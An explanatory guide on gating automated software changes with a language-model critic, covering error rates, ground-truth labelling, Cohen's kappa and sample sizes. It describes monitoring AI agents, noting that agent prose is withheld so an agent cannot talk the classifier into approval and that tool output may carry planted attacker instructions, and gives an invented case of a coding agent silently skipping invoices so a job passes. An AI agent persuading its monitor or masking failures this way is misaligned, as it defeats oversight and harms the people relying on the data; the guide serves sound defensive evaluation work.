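# Using a language-model critic to gate automated changes: measuring agreement with ground truth and deciding when to auto-apply

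## What a critic decides when it gates a change

A critic is a language model that reads a proposed change to a software system and returns a verdict of pass or block. The proposal might be an edit to source code, a new value in a configuration file, or a rewrite of the standing instructions for an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and calling tools). A candidate change is a proposal that was produced wholly or partly by software and has not yet taken effect. The gate is the rule that turns the critic's verdict, together with any other checks, into an action. Some gates only sort the queue for human reviewers, while others auto-apply changes, meaning that a change that passes takes effect without a person approving it first.

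Teams build such gates because changes now arrive faster than people can review them. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the average change merged by a human engineer at Meta contained 105.9% more significant lines of code than a year earlier, and that the number of changes per developer rose 51%. They attribute most of the growth to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded with a system named RADAR, which has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them.

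Human approval can also be a weaker check than it appears. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to run commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while a language-model classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't risking their own code, and Anthropic was testing its own product, so the gap is probably smaller for careful engineers. In August 2026 the company made the classifier the default on several of its plans, but it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

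### From proposal to action

In an invented example, a nightly job copies invoices into a company's accounts, and it crashes whenever an invoice lacks a currency code. An engineer asks a coding agent to stop the crashes, and the agent adds three lines that skip any invoice without a code. The job now finishes, and the code passes every existing test and the type check, which verifies that each value is of the kind the code expects. But the skipped invoices never reach the accounts, and nobody gets a message.

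A critic shown only those three lines has little to object to, because they look like ordinary defensive code. It also needs the engineer's request, the surrounding code and the business rules, such as a rule that no job may drop a financial record without logging it. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a practitioner's guide, includes a working prompt of this kind for a critic of database queries. The prompt contains documentation of the query language, guidelines for judging, and worked examples that pair each outcome with an expert's written critique. It ends by telling the model to write its own critique before its verdict. The guide insists on pass or fail rather than a score from 1 to 5, arguing that people don't know what to do with a 3 or a 4. A gate can hardly use anything else, because a change either takes effect or doesn't.

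A critic's decisions also depend on what its designers leave out of the prompt. The classifier in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results of earlier commands, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that restoring this material made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Likewise, the invoice critic's prompt would omit the agent's assurance that skipping malformed records is standard practice.

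The critic's verdict has no effect until the gate acts on it. The gate can apply the change, block it, or send it to a person. When the critic rejects an action, Claude Code's gate blocks it and returns the reason to the agent, which can then try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over. RADAR sends a rejected change to a human reviewer, and it has stricter requirements for approval than Claude Code does. Its language-model reviewer must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, place every part of the change in a category that Meta considers safe, and find no sign of risk. For changes written by bots, the gate also requires a low enough score from a separate risk model and compliance with fixed rules about which files and sources qualify. The approved change then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it.

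A gate also needs a rule for when the critic returns no usable verdict. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to couple language models with fixed rules, recommend treating a missing, failed or unreadable reply as the cautious outcome. They describe two systems that did the opposite. One recorded an unreachable judge as a "yes", and the other recorded a reply in the wrong format as "clean".

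How much harm a critic can do depends on what the gate allows its verdict to change. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) give the example of a judge that agrees with people 60% of the time. It does no harm if it can only break ties among acceptable answers, but it can do a good deal if it can overturn a correct consensus. They tested this idea by giving the same weak judge different levels of authority on 300 questions. When the judge had the final say, the selected answer was exactly correct 15.67% of the time. The figure was 17.33% when the judge's choice could replace the majority answer only if the retrieved documents supported that choice and not the majority answer. The difference is only five questions, which is weak evidence, but the argument does not depend on the size of the gain.

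### Why errors cost more at a gate than in a ranking

Using language models as judges became popular in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for rating chat assistants. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Rating assistants this way combines many verdicts into one score or ranking, and nobody acts on any single verdict.

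A judge that is often wrong can still identify the better of two assistants when its verdicts are averaged. If one assistant gives the better answer to each of 100 questions, and the judge picks the better answer with a probability of only 60%, independently each time, the majority of its verdicts will favour the right assistant about 97% of the time. A gate that acted on each of those 100 verdicts would make about 40 mistakes.

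Real judges show the same pattern, within limits. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) had five models re-judge 4,000 comparisons between nine chat systems that people had already voted on. On single comparisons, two of the judges agreed only weakly with the voters, scoring 0.27 and 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Yet both judges' rankings of the nine systems matched the voters' ranking on all but two of the 36 pairs of systems. The low kappa partly reflects noise in the votes, since each comparison had a single voter.

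Another of the five judges ordered 15 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the voters. On 16 of the 23 pairs where the voters had a clear preference, its verdicts did not settle on that preference at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair. Collecting more verdicts averages out random errors but not a consistent bias, so even a ranking is only partly protected from a critic's errors. A gate has no such protection, because if the critic passes the invoice edit, the accounts are wrong however many other changes it judges correctly.

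Adams and colleagues describe Meta's RADAR as a shift from using a risk model only to warn reviewers about risky changes to automating the review decision itself for low-risk ones. They report that engineers revert the changes RADAR reviewed at a third of the rate of other changes. RADAR selects for low-risk changes in the first place, so the lower rate is less impressive than it sounds and gives little evidence of how many bad changes the language-model reviewer would catch on its own.

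### What the critic adds to tests and type checks

A critic can be useful even when a change has a test suite. A test can show that a patch is wrong, but passing the test does not show that the patch is correct (*Decided or Open?*, 2026). Tests can miss many incorrect patches. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark on which researchers strengthened the tests and rejected 19.71% of the patches that had previously passed. The top score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

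Adding agent-written tests does not close the gap either. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran tests written by coding agents against 82,579 candidate patches, labelled correct or incorrect by the official tests. The configuration that caught the most incorrect patches rejected 88.57% of them on average, but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Some of its tests required behaviour that nobody had asked for.

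A critic can compare a change with its purpose. Meta's static checks cover file paths, metadata and thresholds, but not what a change does. The language-model reviewer can flag a logic error that matches no known pattern, and it can clear a large but trivial clean-up that a size limit would have stopped. Handschuh and colleagues had a critic review each of 20 rule-set changes three times. In half of the changes, they had planted one decision that contradicted the stated reason for the change. The critic found the planted decision in 29 of 30 reviews, and it made no remark in 29 of 30 reviews of the clean changes. The changes were short and the defects plain, so these figures probably overstate the critic's accuracy. But the invoice edit has the same kind of defect, because the code does what its author intended and that intention does not serve the purpose of the job.

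Tests are still needed alongside a critic. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), a language-model judge accepted none of the bad cases among 292 labelled by people, but it then accepted four of the five merge results that failed a simple mechanical check of the code's structure. A parser catches such faults every time and uses almost no compute, so it makes sense to run the parser first.

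Model and code checks work best together when they miss different things. Handschuh and colleagues report on an invoice-paying agent that should have refused 300 invoices. The model alone paid 178 of them, and code checks alone let 89 through. When either could stop a payment, none of the 300 got through, but the combination held 7 of 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. On a blind set of 600 invoices that should have been refused, run before the developers added further checks, the model alone paid 337, code checks alone let 174 through, and the combination let 29 through. The blind result is the better guide to how a new gate will perform, and it still shows a large gain from combining the checks.

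### Two kinds of error, counted on 400 changes

A critic makes an error when it passes a bad change or blocks a good one. To count these errors, a team needs ground truth, which is a label of good or bad for each change from a source other than the critic. The team can collect the critic's verdicts without risk in shadow mode, where it records the verdicts on real changes while people still make every decision without seeing them.

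Suppose that a team has tested an invented critic, Critic A, on 400 labelled changes, of which 320 are good and 80 are bad.

| | Good changes | Bad changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A passes | 304 | 24 | 328 |
| Critic A blocks | 16 | 56 | 72 |
| Total | 320 | 80 | 400 |

The base rate is the share of candidate changes that are bad, here 80 / 400 = 20%. It would be the same for any critic tested on these changes. The false-pass rate is the share of bad changes that the critic passes, 24 / 80 = 30%. The good-pass rate is the share of good changes that it passes, 304 / 320 = 95%, so it wrongly blocks the other 5%. Both pass rates are calculated among changes with the same label, so the 30% is a share of the 80 bad changes, not of all the changes the critic passes.

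Plain names for errors are clearer than the standard terms, which can have opposite meanings in different sources. Anthropic uses "false negative" for a dangerous action that the classifier lets through, while *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses it for correct code that the model rejects. Someone who applied one source's definition to the other's false-negative rate would confuse wrong approvals with wrong rejections.

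Both rates are needed, because either one is easy to perfect alone. A critic that blocks everything has a false-pass rate of zero but saves nobody any work. Published critics differ in which error they make more often. Anthropic's classifier let through 17% of the dangerous actions in its test and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones, although the first figure rests on only 52 actions and the second on 10,000. The six code reviewers in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) showed the opposite pattern, accepting about 1% of faulty programs and rejecting 10.6% of correct ones. The second figure rose to 16.0% when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Because changing the prompt can shift the rates, a measurement applies only to the critic and prompt that were tested.

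The two errors also have different consequences. A wrongly blocked change takes another attempt by an agent or a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while the harm from a wrongly passed change depends on what it breaks. If a gate had auto-applied every change that Critic A passed, 328 changes would have taken effect without anyone reading them, including 24 bad ones. The team might well accept that if the 24 were clumsy comments, but probably not if they included the invoice edit. The team has to decide which changes may take effect unread, and how much evidence about the critic it wants before allowing that.

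## Collecting labelled changes to test the critic on

Critic A's measured error rates depend on the accuracy of the 400 labels behind them. A wrong label can make a correct verdict count as a mistake, or a mistake count as correct. Labels can come from experts who read each change, tests that the change's author never saw, the later history of the code, or defects that the team plants. Each source misses some bad changes, and different sources miss different ones.

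### Where labels come from

An expert who knows the system can judge whether a change serves its purpose. The engineer who owns the invoice job would label the three-line edit bad even though it passes its tests. But experts are slow. At ten minutes per change, two people who each label 400 changes spend about 133 hours in total. Experts also overlook faults that appear only when the code runs, such as two processes occasionally writing to the same record at once.

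Labelling changes with hidden tests, which neither the coding agent nor the critic has seen, takes far less work. A failed hidden test is good evidence that a change is bad, provided the test checks only for what was requested. A pass is weaker evidence that a change is good, since tests miss many bad changes. Many configuration changes and edits to an agent's instructions have no tests at all.

If engineers later revert a change or trace an outage to it, the change was probably bad. But people also revert sound changes, for instance when a launch slips, and some harm goes unnoticed for months. Nobody would revert the invoice edit, for example, until somebody reconciled the accounts. Meta's revert rates have the same limit, since they count only the failures that an engineer noticed and chose to undo. Rejected changes never ran, so the code's history can't show how they would have behaved.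 A test set built only from reverts and incidents therefore leaves out the bad changes that reviewers caught, which are the kind the critic will have to catch once reviewers stop reading everything.

Bugs that surface late can still yield labels if someone traces them to the changes that caused them. The SZZ method, named after the initials of the three researchers who published it in 2005, starts from a bug fix. It finds the change that last touched each line the fix deleted or altered, and labels that change as the source of the bug. This fails when a fix only adds lines. If an engineer repaired the invoice job by adding a log entry and left the agent's three lines alone, there would be no altered line to trace. The method can also mislabel a change that only re-indented the faulty code.

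The team can plant defects by adding faults to sound changes. It then knows the labels in advance and can make as many examples of a rare fault as it likes. But people plant the faults they can think of, which are often more obvious than the ones agents produce by accident, so a critic that catches 95% of planted defects may catch far fewer in real work. Planted defects also can't be used to estimate how often real changes are faulty.

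For most teams, expert labels on real changes are the best basis for the main test. The experts can consult hidden tests, reverts and traced bugs as evidence, and the critic gets a separate score on planted defects.

### Why an old approval is a weak label

A company with years of code review already has thousands of approvals and comments that it could use as labels. However, an approval shows only that a reviewer let a change through, and the reviewer may not have read it closely. The testers in Anthropic's study let most of the dangerous commands through.

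Suppose reviewers missed half of the 80 bad changes in the running example, and the team used their approvals as labels. A perfect critic would block all 80, but 40 of those blocks would appear in the table as errors. A critic that missed the same changes as the reviewers would get a perfect score. Choosing a critic by this score therefore favours one that repeats the reviewers' mistakes as well as their good judgement.

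Review comments are also unreliable labels. A reviewer may comment on a good change to ask a question, suggest a clearer name or praise the solution, and many bad changes get no comments. A comment also refers to a particular draft, so if the author then fixed the problem, pairing the comment with the final code will label a good change bad. Old comments are more useful for finding drafts worth labelling properly, such as those the author substantially rewrote in response.

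### From a written rule to a test set

The first step is to write a rule for telling good changes from bad ones. For the invoice company, a change might count as bad if it fails to fulfil the request, breaks a business rule, or loses or exposes data. Poor naming, poor formatting or missing comments would not make a change bad. The rule applies to the change as the agent proposed it, before any reviewer improved it.

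Labellers should have more information than the critic. They can run the code, ask its owner about it and read later incident reports, because they have to record whether the change is bad, even if no one could tell from the code alone. Labellers who saw only the three lines of the invoice edit might well approve them for the same reason a critic would, and the critic's mistake would then appear in the table as a correct verdict.

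Two people then label every change without seeing each other's labels or the critic's verdict. Someone who has just read a critic's fluent explanation is more likely to agree with it, which would raise the critic's score without improving the critic. Each labeller also writes down a reason for the label. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* suggests making the reason detailed enough for a new employee to understand, and putting everything the labeller needs on a single screen.

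The same guide recommends a single principal expert over a pair of labellers. It argues that people in an organisation will disagree about what is acceptable, and that relying on one person's judgement keeps the standard consistent. The expert starts with about 30 examples and continues until no new kinds of failure turn up. This works well while a team is drafting the critic's prompt. In the final test, however, nobody catches a lone labeller's mistakes, and each one wrongly raises or lowers the critic's measured agreement. A reasonable compromise is to have two other people label the test changes and let the principal expert settle their disagreements.

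The team records both original labels before anyone discusses a disagreement, because the rate at which two people agree is a useful baseline for the critic's agreement with the labels. The adjudicator then decides the label for each disputed change, still without seeing the critic's verdict, and notes whether one labeller made a mistake or the rule was unclear.

Unclear rules can cause most of the disagreements. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had language models write bibliography entries in BibTeX, a standard format. Simple matching rules settled 93.6% of the fields (author, title, page numbers and so on), and a language-model judge classified the errors in the rest as partly correct, fabricated or taken from a different paper. A person classified 521 of the fields the judge had classified, using the same two-question procedure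 as the judge. The person and the judge agreed on 80.4%, with a kappa of 0.67.

Two fields, entry type and identifier, produced 66 of the 102 disagreements between the judge and the person. When a model had entered a journal article as "miscellaneous", the judge labelled the entry type fabricated, while the person labelled it partly correct because the types were related. When a model had given the identifier of a paper's preprint instead of the published version's, the judge treated it as belonging to a different paper, while the person labelled it partly correct. Without these two fields, kappa was 0.84.

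The instructions left both questions open, so neither reading is careless. The 0.84 therefore helps to locate the fault in the rule, but it should not be quoted as the judge's score, because the judge still has to classify those fields. A team in this position should amend the rule, relabel the affected items and test again on new ones. Rao and Callison-Burch also used a single annotator, so we can't tell from their study how often two people would have disagreed about the same fields.

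The labelled changes go into two sets, one for tuning the critic's prompt and one for the final test. The worked examples inside the prompt must come from the tuning set. If a team chooses the best prompt and measures it on the same changes, its score will partly reflect luck. Suppose the team tries ten prompts, each with a true false-pass rate of 30%, on the same 80 bad changes. If the prompts made their mistakes independently, the best of the ten would appear to pass only about 22%. In practice their mistakes overlap, which reduces this bias but does not remove it. Near-copies, such as the same edit made by an agent to forty services, all belong in one set because they are likely to fail together. Once the team has used the test results to revise the prompt, the test set has become another tuning set, and the next test needs new changes.

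Before labelling starts, the team also has to decide how to draw the sample. If only 2% of changes are bad, a random sample of 400 will contain about eight of them, too few for a useful estimate of the false-pass rate. The team can't know in advance which changes are bad, but it can take extra from groups where faults are more likely. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 recent changes touch payments, and the team draws 200 of those and 200 of the other 9,000. Each sampled payment change then represents 5 changes, and each of the others represents 45. The team has to keep these sampling weights with the labels, as the following invented results show.

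| | Payment changes | Other changes | Unweighted result | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 200 | 200 | 400 | 10,000 |
| Bad | 30 | 2 | 32 (8% of changes) | 240 (2.4% of changes) |
| Bad and passed | 6 | 1 | 7 (22% of bad changes) | 75 (31% of bad changes) |

Without the weights, the team would overstate its base rate more than threefold and understate the false-pass rate. But the weighted 31% depends heavily on one label, because a single sampled change accounts for 45 of the 75 passed changes. Labelling more of the ordinary changes would fix this. Rao and Callison-Burch guarded against categories with too few items by drawing at least two for every combination of field and error type that occurred.

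### Whose judgement the critic has to match

When several people label the same change, the critic's score can depend heavily on how the team combines their answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) cites one study in which a judge's agreement was 0.83 with at least one expert and 0.51 with the majority. The paper reviews 134 studies, and in the 13 whose agreement rates it compares, judges matched experts between 66% and 96% of the time.

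That study is *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, by Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025). GPT-4 and four medical experts each judged 246 pairs of medical summaries, picking the better one or declaring a tie. The 0.83 is less impressive than it looks, because all four experts gave the same answer on only 19.2% of the pairs. On the others, at least two of the three possible answers matched an expert, so a judge that answered at random would have agreed with at least one expert roughly 60% of the time or more. Agreeing with at least one labeller is an even looser standard for a critic with only two verdicts, because whenever one labeller says good and another says bad, either verdict meets it.

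The majority label is a stricter standard, but it was unreliable here because the experts often disagreed. The average kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 across the five datasets, which is little better than chance. On average, each expert matched the majority of the other three 45.1% of the time, and GPT-4 matched it 47.0% of the time. GPT-4's low score is therefore due at least as much to the subjectivity of the question as to the judge itself. Whether an edit drops invoices is less subjective than which of two summaries reads better, so labellers with a clear rule should agree far more often than these experts did.

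Agreement also depended on the labellers' expertise. On the three simpler datasets, GPT-4 agreed with two people who had no medical training 64% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Where GPT-4 and the lay readers differed from the experts, their choices often reflected fluency or surface detail, while the experts cared more about clinical accuracy. An engineer who doesn't know the accounting rules could similarly make a critic look accurate by approving the tidy code that the critic also approves.

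### What a few wrong labels do to the score

Even careful labelling leaves some errors. Suppose that 20% of changes are bad and 5% of labels are wrong at random. In a set of 400, 4 of the 80 bad changes are labelled good and 16 of the 320 good changes are labelled bad. The set then has 92 changes labelled bad and 308 labelled good.

A perfect critic blocks the 80 changes that really are bad and passes the other 320. Its verdict matches the label on 380 changes, or 95%. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. The critic blocks 20% of changes and the labels condemn 23%, so the chance agreement is 0.20 × 0.23 + 0.80 × 0.77 = 0.662. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

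(0.95 − 0.662) / (1 − 0.662) = 0.85

So a critic that never errs gets a kappa of 0.85, and on these labels nobody could tell it apart from one that errs slightly. The false-pass rate is distorted more: the table would show that 16 of 92 "bad" changes passed, or 17%, when the true figure is zero. Good changes outnumber bad ones by four to one, so most label errors are good changes labelled bad. The distortion grows as bad changes become rarer. If 5% of changes were bad and the share of wrong labels stayed the same, half of the changes labelled bad would be good. The perfect critic would then appear to have a false-pass rate of 50% and a kappa of 0.63.

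Critic A passed 24 changes labelled bad. If 5% of its labels were wrong in this way, about 16 of the 24 would be good changes with a bad label, and its true false-pass rate would be nearer 13% than 30%. It is worth having someone recheck all 24, but a team that rechecks only the disagreements will overstate the critic's accuracy, because every correction turns one of the critic's errors into a success. The person rechecking should also get a random sample of the changes on which critic and label agreed, mixed in so that nobody can tell which are which. Suppose Critic A's team does this and finds that the labels were correct, so the false-pass rate remains 30%.

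Errors that the critic shares with its labellers count as agreement and raise its score. This risk is greatest when a language model drafts the labels. Li and colleagues warn that a judge may overlook the errors that models of its own family tend to make. A label-drafting model from the same family would probably overlook them too, so they would not appear as disagreements in the table.

### When either label is defensible

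Some disagreements have no right answer. An agent might cut a timeout from 30 seconds to 10 when there is no record of how fast the service on the other end is. The change is sensible if the service is fast and harmful if it isn't. Or the agent might do what the engineer asked and also tidy a nearby function, when the rule doesn't cover unrequested changes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases like these, in which a single rater could reasonably give more than one rating. It calls this rating indeterminacy and traces it to missing context, as with the timeout, or to an incomplete definition, as with the tidying.

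Raters usually have to pick one label anyway, which loses information. Suppose 60 of 100 engineers call a change bad when forced to choose. Those 60 may be certain, and the other 40 equally certain that it is good. Or 30 may be certain that it is bad, 10 certain that it is good, and 60 willing to accept either label, splitting evenly when forced. The forced choices are the same in both cases, but 60 engineers would accept "bad" as a correct label in the first case and 90 in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no analysis of the forced choices can distinguish such cases unless the instructions say what to choose when both labels fit.

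This matters because people and models break such ties differently. A critic can agree completely with the labellers about a change and still be marked wrong because it picks a different label when forced to choose one. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for a response set, meaning every label they consider reasonable. They compared the two approaches on 11 rating tasks where the judge's ratings fed into a later use such as content filtering. Like a gate, a content filter either lets each item through or blocks it. In the published version, which covers nine models, they report that selecting a judge on forced-choice agreement could yield one that performed up to 31% worse than the judge their method selected.

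The 31% figure comes partly from simulation. The datasets held only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often a rater who gave one answer would also have accepted the other. They repeated the analysis over a range of assumptions. The figure is at the upper end, and a team with a precise rule would probably lose much less.

They first recommend removing the indeterminacy where possible, for instance by adding a "maybe" option with a clear definition. A labelling form for code changes could offer "good", "bad" and "either is defensible", with an instruction to choose the last whenever a competent engineer could argue for both. The team then decides how to count that answer, which should depend on what the gate does. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a content moderator who filters out anything toxic under at least one reasonable reading. For a gate that auto-applies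 changes, the equivalent is to count "either is defensible" as bad, because blocking such a change usually does little harm. It makes sense to report these changes separately as well, since passing a debatable timeout is a much smaller failure than passing the invoice edit.

A team that has already collected two-way labels doesn't need to start again. It can ask its labellers for both a forced choice and every acceptable label on a small subset of items, then use the answers to estimate how they choose when both labels are acceptable. In the researchers' experiments, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting every acceptable label for all items.

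## Computing Cohen's kappa and its margin of error

The simplest way to score Critic A is by raw agreement, the share of changes on which its verdict matches the label. Critic A passed 304 good changes and blocked 56 bad ones, so its raw agreement is 360 / 400 = 90%.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a critic that passed every change unread would match all 320 good labels and reach 80%. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, gives an example of the same problem. Two observers each agree with a third on 80 of 100 cases, even though one found half of the 20 cases that the third called "yes" and the other answered "no" every time.

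Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960, in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, to correct for agreement expected by chance. In Bland's example, kappa is 0.37 for the observer who found half the cases and zero for the one who always said "no".

### How much agreement to expect by chance

Imagine shuffling Critic A's 400 verdicts and dealing them back to the changes at random. There would still be 328 passes and 72 blocks, but they would have nothing to do with the code. Since 80% of the changes are good, about 80% of the passes (262.4) would land on good changes. About 20% of the blocks (14.4) would land on bad ones. Verdict and label would therefore match on 276.8 of the 400 changes, or 69.2%. The same sum in proportions gives the chance agreement, p_e:

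p_e = 0.82 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.692

Chance agreement is the critic's pass rate times the share of good labels, plus its block rate times the share of bad labels. If the critic passed half the changes and half the labels were good, chance agreement would be 50%. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, calculate that it rises to 90.5% when two raters each put 95% of items in the same category. On a codebase where 5% of changes are bad, a critic that blocked 5% of all changes and had a raw agreement of 90% would therefore do slightly worse than chance.

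The shuffle is only a baseline. It doesn't mean that Critic A guessed on 69% of the changes.

### From chance agreement to kappa

Perfect agreement would beat chance by 1 − 0.692 = 0.308. Critic A beat it by 0.90 − 0.692 = 0.208. Kappa is the second number as a share of the first. With p_o for the observed raw agreement, the formula is:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = 0.208 / 0.308 = 0.675

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest that kappa is often easier to understand in terms of disagreement. Critic A's verdicts disagree with the labels on 10% of changes, and shuffled verdicts would disagree on 30.8%. The critic therefore disagrees about a third as often as expected by chance, and kappa is one minus that fraction.

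For the critic that passes everything, chance agreement is 1 × 0.80 + 0 × 0.20 = 0.80. Its raw agreement is also 0.80, so its kappa is zero. The same raw agreement gives a higher kappa when chance agreement is lower. Li and colleagues cite a healthcare study in which a judge agreed with the experts 80% of the time and had a kappa of 0.59, which implies a chance agreement of about 51%.

Kappa is 1 only when every verdict matches its label, and is otherwise lower than raw agreement. It is negative when raters agree less often than they would by chance. In a critic's test, a clearly negative value is most likely caused by a bug. For example, if the team's script had swapped "pass" and "block", Critic A's raw agreement would be 10% and its kappa −0.30.

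### The margin of error

Another 400 changes from the same source would give a somewhat different kappa. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. Bland gives a simple formula, in which n is the number of labelled changes:

SE = √(p_o × (1 − p_o) / n) / (1 − p_e) = √(0.90 × 0.10 / 400) / 0.308 = 0.015 / 0.308 = 0.0487

The standard error of the raw agreement is 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. Kappa rescales the range from chance agreement to perfect agreement so that it runs from 0 to 1. That range is only 0.308 wide here, so dividing by it more than triples the error. If chance agreement were 0.905, the divisor would be 0.095 and the error would grow more than tenfold.

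A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For Critic A, that is 0.675 ± 0.095, or about 0.58 to 0.77. If the team repeated the test many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the critic's true kappa.

The simple formula is Cohen's own, and it is slightly wrong. In *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) traced the mistake to contradictory assumptions about which totals in the table are fixed, and published a correction. The old formula overestimated the standard error in the many numerical examples they studied. In one with 200 cases, the correction reduced it from 0.062 to 0.054. For Critic A, the correction reduces the standard error from 0.0487 to 0.0475 and the interval is still 0.58 to 0.77, so the simple formula is good enough for a calculation by hand.

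More labels narrow the interval, but slowly. If Critic A's proportions stayed the same, the simple formula would give these results:

| Labelled changes | Standard error | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.097 | 0.48 to 0.87 |
| 400 | 0.049 | 0.58 to 0.77 |
| 1,600 | 0.024 | 0.63 to 0.72 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. The first 400 labels therefore reduce it much more than the next 400, and a team with 1,600 might do better to save some for a later version of the critic.

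The interval accounts only for which changes were sampled, not for who labelled them, which can matter far more. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. It measured correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts' scores and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers' scores, although each panel's combined ratings were reliable. Rating more summaries would not close a gap like that, so the team should report who supplied the labels next to the interval.

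### How many labels to collect

A team can choose its margin before it pays for any labels. Cantor (1996), in *Sample-Size Calculations for Cohen's Kappa*, starts from the corrected formula and reduces the planning to one division:

number of labels = Q / (target standard error)²

Cantor tabulates Q for different values of kappa and different rates of marking changes as bad. A margin of ±0.10 at 95% confidence requires a standard error of 0.10 / 1.96 = 0.051. If the critic and the ground-truth labels each mark 20% of changes as bad and the team expects a kappa of 0.6, Q is 1.018 and the team needs about 390 labels. The table below gives the rounded number of labels for other cases with the same margin.

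| Share that critic and labels each call bad | Kappa of 0.6 | Kappa of 0.7 | Whatever kappa turns out to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 570 | 850 |
| 20% | 390 | 310 | 500 |
| 50% | 250 | 200 | 380 |

Rare bad changes make kappa expensive to measure. The last column is the safe choice for a critic that nobody has tested before.

Showing that kappa exceeds some minimum takes more labels than estimating it, unless the true kappa is well above the minimum. Suppose the team wants evidence that kappa is above 0.6, and the true value is 0.7. By Cantor's method, it needs about 590 labels for an 80% chance of succeeding, if it accepts a 5% risk of a false positive. Critic A's 400 labels don't show that its kappa is above 0.6, since the interval starts at 0.58. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of how chatbots yield to pressure in medical conversations, planned a test of this kind for its language-model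 judge. It set the minimum at 0.60, the start of the "substantial" band on the Landis-Koch scale, and had two people label 480 items. The judge's kappa was 0.866, far enough above the minimum that 480 items were more than enough.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a much smaller sample, at least 30 human labels for each condition in an evaluation, for studies that combine a few human labels with many judge scores to estimate an average. With 30 labels, Critic A's margin would be about ±0.35, which is too wide for deciding whether to trust a gate.

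### When to use a bootstrap

The formulas assume that estimates of kappa vary symmetrically around the true value, which isn't so when errors are few. Bland's rule of thumb is that the sample should contain more than about five agreements and five disagreements. Critic A easily meets this, with 40 disagreements. But if a critic tested on 100 changes passes 3 of the 20 bad ones and makes no other mistake, it has only three disagreements. Its kappa is 0.90, and the simple interval runs from 0.79 to 1.01, even though kappa cannot exceed 1.

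A bootstrap avoids this by estimating the variation from the sample itself. The team draws 400 changes at random from its sample of 400, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each change keeps its verdict and label. The team computes kappa for this new set, repeats the procedure a thousand times or more, and sorts the results. The middle 95% form the interval, which can never extend above 1.

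Vanbelle and colleagues suggest methods such as the bootstrap when the coefficient is above about 0.90, but warn that no method works well with two raters and fewer than about 30 items. In their example, two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart-rate traces with a kappa of 0.69, and the interval runs from 0.38 to 1.00. Resampling also cannot produce errors that are absent from the sample, so if a critic made no mistakes on 50 changes, every resample would have a kappa of 1 and the interval would have zero width.

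The bootstrap also works for samples that the simple formula doesn't cover. A team that oversampled payment changes should resample those and the other changes separately, then apply the sampling weights each time it computes kappa. Related changes need to be resampled as a group, as *Why LLMs Give In* did with items from the same medical question. To compare two critics tested on the same changes, the team can compute both kappas on every resample and find the interval for their difference. This is more sensitive than checking whether two separate intervals overlap, because it accounts for both critics being tested on the same easy and hard changes.

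Vanbelle and colleagues found that several common statistical packages print a standard error that is valid only for testing whether kappa is zero. The difference would be small for Critic A (0.050 against 0.048). But if both raters called 10% of changes bad and kappa were 0.4, the printed error would be about a third too small, going by Cantor's figures.

### Repeated runs, several labellers and missing labels

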